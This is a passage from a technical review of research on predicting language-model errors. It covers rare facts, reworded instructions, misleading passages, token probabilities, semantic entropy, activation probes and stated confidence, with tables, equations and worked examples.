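Reasoning reduces the gap in failure rates between rare and popular facts from about 21 percentage points to 12.5, but it also concentrates the remaining failures more among rare facts. The ratio of the two rates rises from 2.4 to about 4. With equal numbers of popular and rare facts, rarity alone would predict failures with an AUROC of about 0.64 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Rarity is a useful but modest predictor, particularly since the comparison leaves out the middle three-fifths of pages, where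 popularity differs less.

Small models more often lack the fact altogether. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured where the right answer ranked among each model's possible next words. Its median rank was fifth or sixth for common facts, but 42nd in one model and 16th in the other for rare facts. Drawing a few more samples from models like these would seldom produce the right answer about a rare fact.

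### Familiar tasks in altered wording

A model may also fail on a task that is common in its training data if the request puts it in a less familiar form. What the model has learned can depend on the phrasing and setting of the training examples, and a high benchmark score may partly reflect tuning to the benchmark's prompts.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. They gave each request nine close variants. Three rephrased it, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail of the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400" words to "around 450". GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original requests, but it satisfied all ten versions for only 78.4% of them.

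That drop could occur even if the variants were no harder. A model that failed each version independently 4.1% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed all ten more often than that because its failures clustered in certain groups of requests, which should make the failures easier to predict.

Some requirements are much more fragile than others, and models differ widely. On requests with a word limit, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 96.0% and passed all ten versions 88.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B, an open model, had an accuracy of 83.1% but passed all ten only 40.0% of the time. The gap between the two models was therefore 13 points on single requests and 48 points across close variants. Dong and colleagues suspect that word limits are hard because models process text in tokens, which don't always match words. Requests to write entirely in capitals were the most fragile, with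 an average drop of 41 points across six models.

Rewording a request seems to matter less than changing what it asks for. GPT-5 passed an original request and all three of its variants 90.4% of the time when the variants were rephrasings, and 86.5% of the time when they added a requirement. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on factual recall in 104 comparisons, but these measured overall performance, so phrasing could still help or hurt on individual questions.

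Reversing a factual question did lower recall. A model may correctly name the club where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at that club. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning cut the gap from about 9 points to 2.

Dong and colleagues tried to predict these failures before the model answers by using the perplexity of the prompt, which should be high when the wording is unfamiliar. On two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this had an AUROC of 0.53 and 0.50, about as good as guessing. Asking the models how confident they were of following the instruction did little better, at 0.52 and 0.55. A classifier that uses the models' internal activations reached about 0.76.

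Odd wording is therefore a poor warning sign, at least in small models, partly because the changes that cause failures don't look odd. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, changing a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many requests fail, though 610 is no stranger a limit than 600.

Repeating the same request reveals only some of these failures. Llama 3.3 70B passed ten repeated attempts at the same request 85.6% of the time, but passed the original and its nine variants only 71.0% of the time. Part of the gap exists because some variants were harder. Still, a team will learn more about a prompt's reliability by trying several versions of it than by running one version many times.

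### Irrelevant material that looks relevant

Irrelevant material can cause an error by leading the model to misjudge what kind of problem it is solving. For example, in a microeconomics problem, the solver must first decide whether a budget limit affects the best choice. If that decision is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic that follows is correct.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Shi and colleagues that a single irrelevant sentence sharply reduced accuracy on school arithmetic. Akimitsu's experiment used 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem had a clean version and a version with a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but left the answer and the method unchanged. The problems had a median length of 226 words, and the red herring typically added 37.

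Akimitsu put each version to 38 models with and without a request for a full explanation, which made four conditions per problem. Each model answered every condition five times, giving 45,402 usable responses. A separate model graded them against the verified answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The main estimate comes from this equation:

$$y = \beta_1 d + \beta_2 e + \gamma_{\text{model}} + \alpha_{\text{problem}} + \varepsilon$$

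Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *d* is 1 if the red herring is present, and *e* is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. The *γ* and *α* terms account for how good each model is and how hard each problem is, and *ε* is the remaining variation. Because every problem appears both with and without the red herring, differences in problem difficulty cannot explain *β*₁.

The red herring lowered the chance of a right answer by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the red herring's effect. Accuracy fell from 55.2% to 43.6% when no explanation was requested and from 62.2% to 49.1% when one was.

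Stronger models did not lose less accuracy either. Those that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference well within the noise. Across models, accuracy on the clean problems did not correlate with the size of the loss.

The misled answers also looked normal. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, models supplied them 93.2% of the time on clean problems and 92.4% with the red herring. The final answer followed from the written reasoning in 85.9% and 84.6% of responses, respectively. But the share of correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. With the red herring, the models used no more tokens and responded about 12% faster.

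The red herring barely changed average consistency across the five attempts. The score is 1 when a model never changes its answer and drops by 0.2 for each change. The average went from 0.860 to 0.867 when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, and from 0.878 to 0.869 when it did. Consistency fell by 0.015 in models that reason by default and rose by about as much in models with no reasoning mode, which therefore repeated their wrong answers more steadily. Akimitsu set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This has no effect on some models but reduces variation in the others, so consistency might be more informative at a higher temperature.

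Akimitsu also asked each model, in a separate call, to rate the difficulty of every version from 1 to 10 without solving it. Ratings of clean problems correlated with accuracy at only −0.185. The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their ratings gave little information about the rest. The table divides the model-problem pairs into four groups by rating. The last column gives the estimated loss after removing pairs in which the model failed all ten clean attempts, assuming those pairs contributed nothing to the loss.

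| Model's rating of the clean problem | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, red herring | Loss in points | Pairs never solved | Loss among other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (1.0–4.0) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% | about 21 |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% | about 16 |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% | about 13 |
| Hardest (7.6–9.5) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% | about 11 |

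The loss was nearly three times as large on the problems rated easiest as on those rated hardest. Akimitsu points out that part of this difference arises because a model that never solves the clean problem can't do worse when the red herring is added. Such pairs of model and problem are three times as common in the hardest group. With them removed, the loss is still about twice as large in the easiest group as in the hardest.

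Akimitsu's regressions show the same weakening. In the full data, each extra point of rated difficulty reduces the loss by 1.8 percentage points. Without the never-solved pairs, the figure is about 1.4 and only marginally significant, and it is smaller still among pairs that a model solved at least half the time. Problems rated easy therefore seem more vulnerable, but the evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that a low difficulty rating offers no protection.

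A reviewer who skipped the problems rated easiest would miss errors in a third of the skipped answers for clean versions and half for misleading ones. The ratings were also less informative with the red herring, when the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest groups was 17 points, compared with 28.5 on clean problems.

Akimitsu's title claims that misled models are more confident, but the evidence is thin. Models rated the misleading versions 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale (*p* = 0.071), and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0, so they may not have rated these versions easier at all. The interval does make it unlikely that they rated them noticeably harder, which they would need to do for the ratings to be a useful warning.

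The experiment covers one subject, and its red herrings were deliberate. It shows how much damage such passages can do, but not how often ordinary requests contain them.

### What a checker can see before the answer

A program can look up the popularity of a named person or place as soon as a request arrives, so a checking rule can use rarity directly. The rule should allow for obscure facts about popular subjects, such as the lesser-known tributaries of a famous river, because popularity describes the subject rather than the particular fact. For altered wording, the kind of requirement is more useful than the unfamiliarity of the phrasing, which is almost uninformative. A program can detect a requirement such as a word limit or a demand for capitals, and can usually test whether the finished answer meets it.

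Misleading material is the hardest to detect, since recognising that a passage is irrelevant takes much of the understanding needed to solve the problem. A checker can remove a suspect passage and ask again. If the answer changes, either the passage was misleading the model or the problem needed it, and the checker still has to work out which. Akimitsu recommends an independent solver, but another model that reads the same text may be misled by the same passage. A threshold tuned on clean requests would not catch the misled answers, because they look much like the ones it was tuned to accept.

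## Token probabilities, agreement between samples, and internal activations

Signals from a model's own computation are specific to that model and usually to the individual answer, unlike a request's popularity, length or difficulty for people, which are the same for every model. These signals include the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, the differences between its repeated answers to the same request, and its internal activations. A program can collect them without asking the model to judge its own answer.

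Which of these signals a team can use often depends on its access to the model, because many commercial models return only text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts published methods by the access, training and computation they need. The table applies those criteria to five common signals.

| Signal | What a program computes | Access needed | Extra cost per request |
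|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Probability of the chosen letter or word | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Sequence likelihood | Combined probability of every word in the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Answer frequency | Share of repeated answers that match the most common one | Text only | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers across different meanings | Text only, in its simplest form | Several more answers, plus comparing their meanings |
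| Activation probe | Weighted sum of numbers inside the network | The model's internals | Almost none, once someone has trained it on graded answers |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token *y* it computes a score *L*(*y*), called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

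$$P(y)=\frac{e^{L(y)}}{\sum_{z}e^{L(z)}}$$

On a multiple-choice question, the signal is the probability of the letter the model chose. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and all other tokens are negligible, the probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the signal for an answer of A is 0.83. The signal takes no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities to generate its answer.

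*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) tested this signal on 15 chat models. The 2024 preprint gives detailed results for 14 models, which each answered questions from five datasets in two phrasings. The probabilities were consistently too high, and more accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, with *p* = 0.47). But the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in more accurate models (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83).

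| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the option probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but the signal was far more useful for predicting GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that the signal will rank a model's answers well by how likely they are to be wrong, so a team has to measure the signal on its own model.

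Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the effect of instruction tuning that Müller and colleagues found, although a few Mistral models were exceptions. Calibration error was much larger on mathematics and graduate-level science than on questions that mostly test recall.

Tuning could spoil calibration but leave the ranking intact. Suppose it doubled every logit. The signal for the question above would rise from 0.83 to 0.98, and for a harder question with logits of 3, 2, 2 and 1 it would rise from 0.53 to 0.78. If the original figures were calibrated, the new ones would be far too high, but the harder question would still have the lower figure. Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

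When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning often determines the final letter before the model writes it, so the probability of that letter can be close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Müller and colleagues found this pattern in the gpt-oss and Magistral models. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models seemed to consider several options for longer, and their probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated. These differences were more closely related to the model's developer than to its size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training caused them.

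A free-form answer has many tokens, and a program has to combine their probabilities. The likelihood of the whole answer is their product, which programs usually compute as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{answer})=\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid \text{request},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token answer has a likelihood of 0.90 and a 200-token answer has one of 0.13, even if both are correct. Averaging the logarithms removes this effect, but it also reduces the influence of the few words that matter. If one of the 200 tokens, such as the year in a date, has a probability of only 0.1, the average, converted back to a probability, falls only from 0.990 to 0.979. A model may also divide its probability among several phrasings of the same fact, which makes each of them look unlikely.

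These weaknesses matter less when answers are short. Ou and colleagues ranked 16 signals on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Sequence likelihood came just behind the two best measures of agreement. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that, on clinical questions with longer answers, both the average token probability and the likelihood of the whole answer were generally poor at ranking errors and poorly calibrated. Müller and colleagues had a similar problem with a method that compares the meanings of alternative tokens and multiplies the results. Its scores fell towards zero as answers got longer and had no meaningful relation to correctness.

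### Agreement between samples

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The simplest measure of agreement is answer frequency, which is how often the most common answer appears when the model answers the same question several times.

Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it in *Nature* in 2024, building on work that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published in 2023. The program samples several answers and uses a second, smaller model to test whether each pair has the same meaning, which it takes to be so if each answer implies the other. It then puts matching answers in one group and computes

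$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where *p* with subscript *c* is the share of answers in group *c*. The original version weights each answer by its probability, but a simpler version just counts answers and needs only their text.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Seven answers name Canberra in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. If the three wrong answers each named a different city, the answer frequency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

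Semantic entropy detects errors that change from one sample to the next, but not errors the model repeats. If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney every time, the entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered Canberra every time. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford research group behind the method, notes that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, though different errors need not have the same cause.

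In the long-form benchmark by Müller and colleagues, answer frequency was the best calibrated of four signals. The benchmark covers 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, with ten responses to each prompt. More frequent answers were more accurate on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, and answers varied more on the harder datasets. However, the comparison was weak because two of the other signals relied on the model's judgment of its own answer, the third was the token method whose scores fell towards zero, and semantic entropy was not tested.

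Answer frequency may not be calibrated. A frequency of 0.7 means that the model would give the same answer about 70% of the time, but answers with that frequency may be right more or less often than that. With ten samples, the frequency also has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

Testoni and Calixto tested semantic entropy on 1,810 clinical questions with ten open models. They sampled ten answers per question and shuffled the options each time so that a preference for a particular letter would not look like agreement. Semantic entropy did best overall at both ranking and calibration, even on a model with only 3 billion parameters. But its reliability varied between medical specialties and between types of question, such as diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital that relied on the overall figure could badly misjudge how reliable it is in a single department.

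The two agreement measures at the top of Ou and colleagues' ranking compare each pair of answers for similarity instead of sorting answers into groups. Like the other signals, they performed very differently across tasks. On the smallest Qwen3 model, both had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia but only 0.55 on 164 programming problems. One likely reason is that programs that look quite different can do the same thing, while a small difference between two nearly identical programs can make one of them fail.

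Sampling fewer answers takes less compute. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used five samples and measured the entropy of the final answers, which they call answer instability. They gave 130 prompts to each of four models and took the most common answer as the model's response.

| Model | AUROC of answer instability |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 |
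| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 |

The figure for GPT-4o is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made few errors. Semantic entropy did about equally well on all four models, but this is hardly independent support. Arana and colleagues point out that the answers were numbers, option letters or a pass or fail, so grouping them by meaning is nearly the same calculation as counting identical answers.

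Results also differed by task. AUROC was 0.68 on school mathematics, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on instructions such as "write a sentence without any digits". The last figure has little practical value because, for those instructions, the program measured how often the samples passed or failed a rule-based test, and a program that can run the test can check the answer directly.

Five samples can produce only seven different entropy values, and most of the information is in whether all five agree. Samples can also agree by chance, since a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce five matching answers in 59% of cases and ten matching answers in 35%.

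The main disadvantage is the extra computation. Ten samples require about ten times as much generation as one, and comparing the meanings of ten answers can mean testing up to 45 pairs, each in both directions. Gal, the *Nature* paper's senior author, argued in a University of Oxford announcement that this is worthwhile where reliability matters. The extra computation is easier to justify for a one-line medical answer than for a software task that takes an agent hours.

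### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses this list to estimate whether the answer will be right. To train one, a developer has the model answer questions with known answers, records the activations *h* at one layer and one position in the text, and fits a set of weights *w* and an offset *b*:

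$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The model computes the activations anyway, so using the probe takes only a little arithmetic. The probe can predict an error from the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. If applied after the answer, it can also use what the model wrote.

The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper in which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a predictor to estimate from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They used private models and released no code, as Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, point out. Their own version uses six open models and an even simpler probe. It takes the average activations for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, draws a line from one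 average to the other, and scores a new question by its position along that line:

$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. Fitting the probe to 10,000 stored examples took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. The probe worked reasonably well with only 160 graded questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from 48,540.

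Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and then tested it on other kinds of question. They compared it with a predictor that learned from the same trivia but used only a numerical encoding of the question's text. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test questions | AUROC, activation probe | AUROC, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 |
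| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.57 |

On the other five models, the text-only predictor was slightly better on trivia but usually worse on new subjects. Unlike the question's text, the activations probably contain information about whether the model can recall the fact.

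Some of the errors were easy to detect. Several models answered some questions with "I don't know", which was counted as wrong. These answers had the lowest probe scores, but no reader would mistake them for confident answers. By contrast, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882 on a question with one of the highest scores. Near misses like this are hard for both the probe and a reader to detect.

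The trivia probe failed completely on school mathematics problems, but probes trained on mathematics can predict mathematical errors. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes and obtained AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.84 for single answers from two Qwen2.5-Math models. The activations contain useful information, but a probe trained on trivia doesn't pick it up. A team therefore needs to train its probe on graded answers from the kind of work it intends to check.

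The same probably applies to code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts from the prompt alone whether a model's first attempt will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. The researchers removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations before training the probe, so it can't simply be measuring length. But they drew the training and test tasks from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar code.

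Lugoloobi and colleagues show why it matters to compare a probe with a simple text-based predictor. On programming problems, their probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, but a predictor that used only the words in the problem reached 0.86, so most of what the probe could predict was available from the text.

Probes on the question also became less informative when a model reasoned for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at low reasoning effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76, but it was worse than the simple probe at every effort level when the target was the share of attempts that succeeded. A plausible reason for the decline is that with longer reasoning, the outcome depends more on the reasoning itself, which a probe on the question cannot detect.

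Those experiments also show that difficulty for a model differs from difficulty for people. On about 4,000 competition problems, activations predicted how hard students found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, at every effort level, a probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did.

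A probe has more information once the model has answered. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 7,227 trivia questions. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and used a probe to predict the model's verdict from its activations at the line break after the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.99 across all answers and 0.96 on wrong answers alone. The best combination of output signals, such as token probabilities and stated confidence, reached 0.91 and 0.72. The line break comes before the request for a verdict, so the model must have computed much of its assessment without being asked for one.

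These high figures measure how well the probe predicts the verdict, and the verdict is often wrong. The model approved 68% of its incorrect answers, so a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would miss most of the errors. For cases where the model changed a wrong answer, Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict whether the new answer would be correct. The outward signs were no better than chance (0.48), and the probe was only slightly better (0.61).

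### Errors that every sample repeats

A model may repeat the same wrong answer because its training data contains a common misconception, or because the request contains a misleading passage, as in Akimitsu's economics problems. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

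Tan and colleagues then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC range across four models and two question sets. "Same set" means the probe's training questions came from the set used to test it.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
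| Probe, same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe on two models, same set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected them because every sample agreed. Token probabilities were also nearly useless on these repeated errors, so comparing samples and checking token probabilities will often miss the same mistakes. Probes lost some accuracy but remained useful.

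The last row adds a second model, which reads the first model's answer. A second probe uses this model's activations, and the program combines the two probes' scores. This helps because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding the larger Llama model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88. The best combination gave 85% of the weight to the Llama probe, so most of the useful information came from the second model.

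Agreement between samples can become a worse signal as models improve if self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 for errors that vary and 0.45 for errors that repeat. If a quarter of the errors repeat, the overall AUROC is 0.79. If 80% repeat, it falls to 0.54, even though the signal detects each type as well as before.

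Some current models may already be close to the second case. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were on questions it got wrong in all four attempts. Plaut and colleagues found that token probabilities become more useful as accuracy rises, which seems to conflict with this. But their comparison ends with GPT-4 Turbo and includes weak models that were often close to guessing, whose errors no signal could predict well. The trend they found may not continue once most of the remaining errors are stable.

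### Adding a probe to entropy

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system releases only its lowest-entropy answers. It tests four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. When Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions, a large group of its answers had zero entropy, and many of those were wrong.

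Zero-entropy answers set a floor on the error rate. If 12% of them are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring the error rate below 12%, because they all have the same score. For example, when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based signals could get the error rate below 15% unless the system refused nearly every question.

Phillips and colleagues add a probe that estimates from the question whether the answer will be right. They use logistic regression to combine this estimate with the entropy into one risk score. The score can distinguish between answers with the same entropy, and combining the two signals raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91 on Qwen3's trivia answers.

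The remedy is less reliable than their summary suggests. The table shows AUROC for semantic entropy alone, then with the probe added.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

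Adding the probe helped in five of the twelve cases and hurt in seven, though one of the five gains is too small to show after rounding. With about 150 test questions in each case, most of the differences could be due to chance, but the drop for Ministral on medical questions is large. One possible cause is that Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the combined score on the same questions. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the regression may have given it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

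Adding the probe to the average token probability had a much clearer benefit, improving AUROC in ten of the twelve cases. The probe is therefore a worthwhile addition for a team that can't generate repeated samples. It can also help a cautious system, which depends mainly on its safest answers, even when AUROC, which covers the whole ranking, gets worse. For Ministral on biomedical questions, adding it to entropy lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79, but the combined score could reach low error rates that entropy alone could not.

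### Uncertainty without error

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. A model may give several different answers that are all acceptable, for example when asked how many levels Pac-Man has. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues grouped questions by estimated ambiguity, the error rate rose strongly with semantic entropy for the least ambiguous questions but was about the same at low and high entropy for the most ambiguous ones.

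As a remedy, they train separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and mix the two predictions according to how ambiguous the question seems. They score the result with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a set built around ambiguous questions, and on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous. The mutual-information signal measures how much the model's answers depend on answers it has already given.

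| Signal and question set | Ambiguity ignored | True ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Highest answer probability, AmbigQA | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Highest answer probability, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy did worse than the simpler probability signal on both sets, and it improved more when information about ambiguity was added. This fits the idea that a spread of valid meanings makes semantic entropy a less reliable predictor of errors.

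Oddly, estimated ambiguity helped more than the true labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a graded estimate contains more information than a yes-or-no label. But in the last row, the true labels made no difference while the estimate nearly tripled the score, so the estimate probably also contains information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. When the predictor already used all six of their uncertainty signals, adding the estimate raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA. A team that combines several signals may therefore get most of the large gains without estimating ambiguity.

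## Asking the model how sure it is, or asking it to recheck

The easiest way to get an error signal is to ask the model how confident it is. Like measuring agreement between samples, this method needs only the model's text output, but it requires a few extra words instead of several extra answers. The stated confidence is also generated text, however, so it can be plausible but wrong, just as the answer can.

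Researchers ask models for their confidence in several ways. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask for an option letter and a probability from 0 to 100 together, and their prompt gives 25 as the right figure for a blind guess among four options. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) have the model give every option a probability and then divide each by the total, so that 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.67, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.08. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks for confidence after the model has answered. The model receives the question, the options and its earlier choice, and picks one of ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), without explaining.

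### Why the figures cluster on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct.

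The confidence figures might cluster because the questions were about equally hard, or because round numbers are common in the text models learn from. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the scale. About a fifth of the whole numbers from 0 to 73 are multiples of five, but 77% of GPT-5.2's figures on that scale were, compared with 94% on the usual scale. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's figures were well outside it. The number a model writes therefore depends partly on which numbers are familiar. Michael and colleagues point out that people also round their confidence to the nearest 5%, and that models learn from what people write.

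When a model's stated confidence clusters on a few values, any threshold is coarse, just as it is when many answers have zero entropy. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used at most 12 distinct values on a set of classification questions. The researchers got a finer signal by averaging over the digits the model might have written. If the first digit had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, it counted as 8.6. In one comparison, a system had to reject 39.7% of the answers to reach 98% accuracy using the written figures, but 28.1% using the averages. However, the method needs token probabilities, so it loses the main advantage of stated confidence, which is that it works without them.

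Asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 20 requires no extra access to the model, and all seven models in that part of Dai and Wang's experiment did better with this scale than with 0 to 100. The gains were small. On a measure where 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the model's ability allows, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

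### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

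Different sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and predicts the age at which they will die. It then states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability:

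$$p=\sum_{i=\hat{y}-r}^{\hat{y}+r} S_i\,q_i$$

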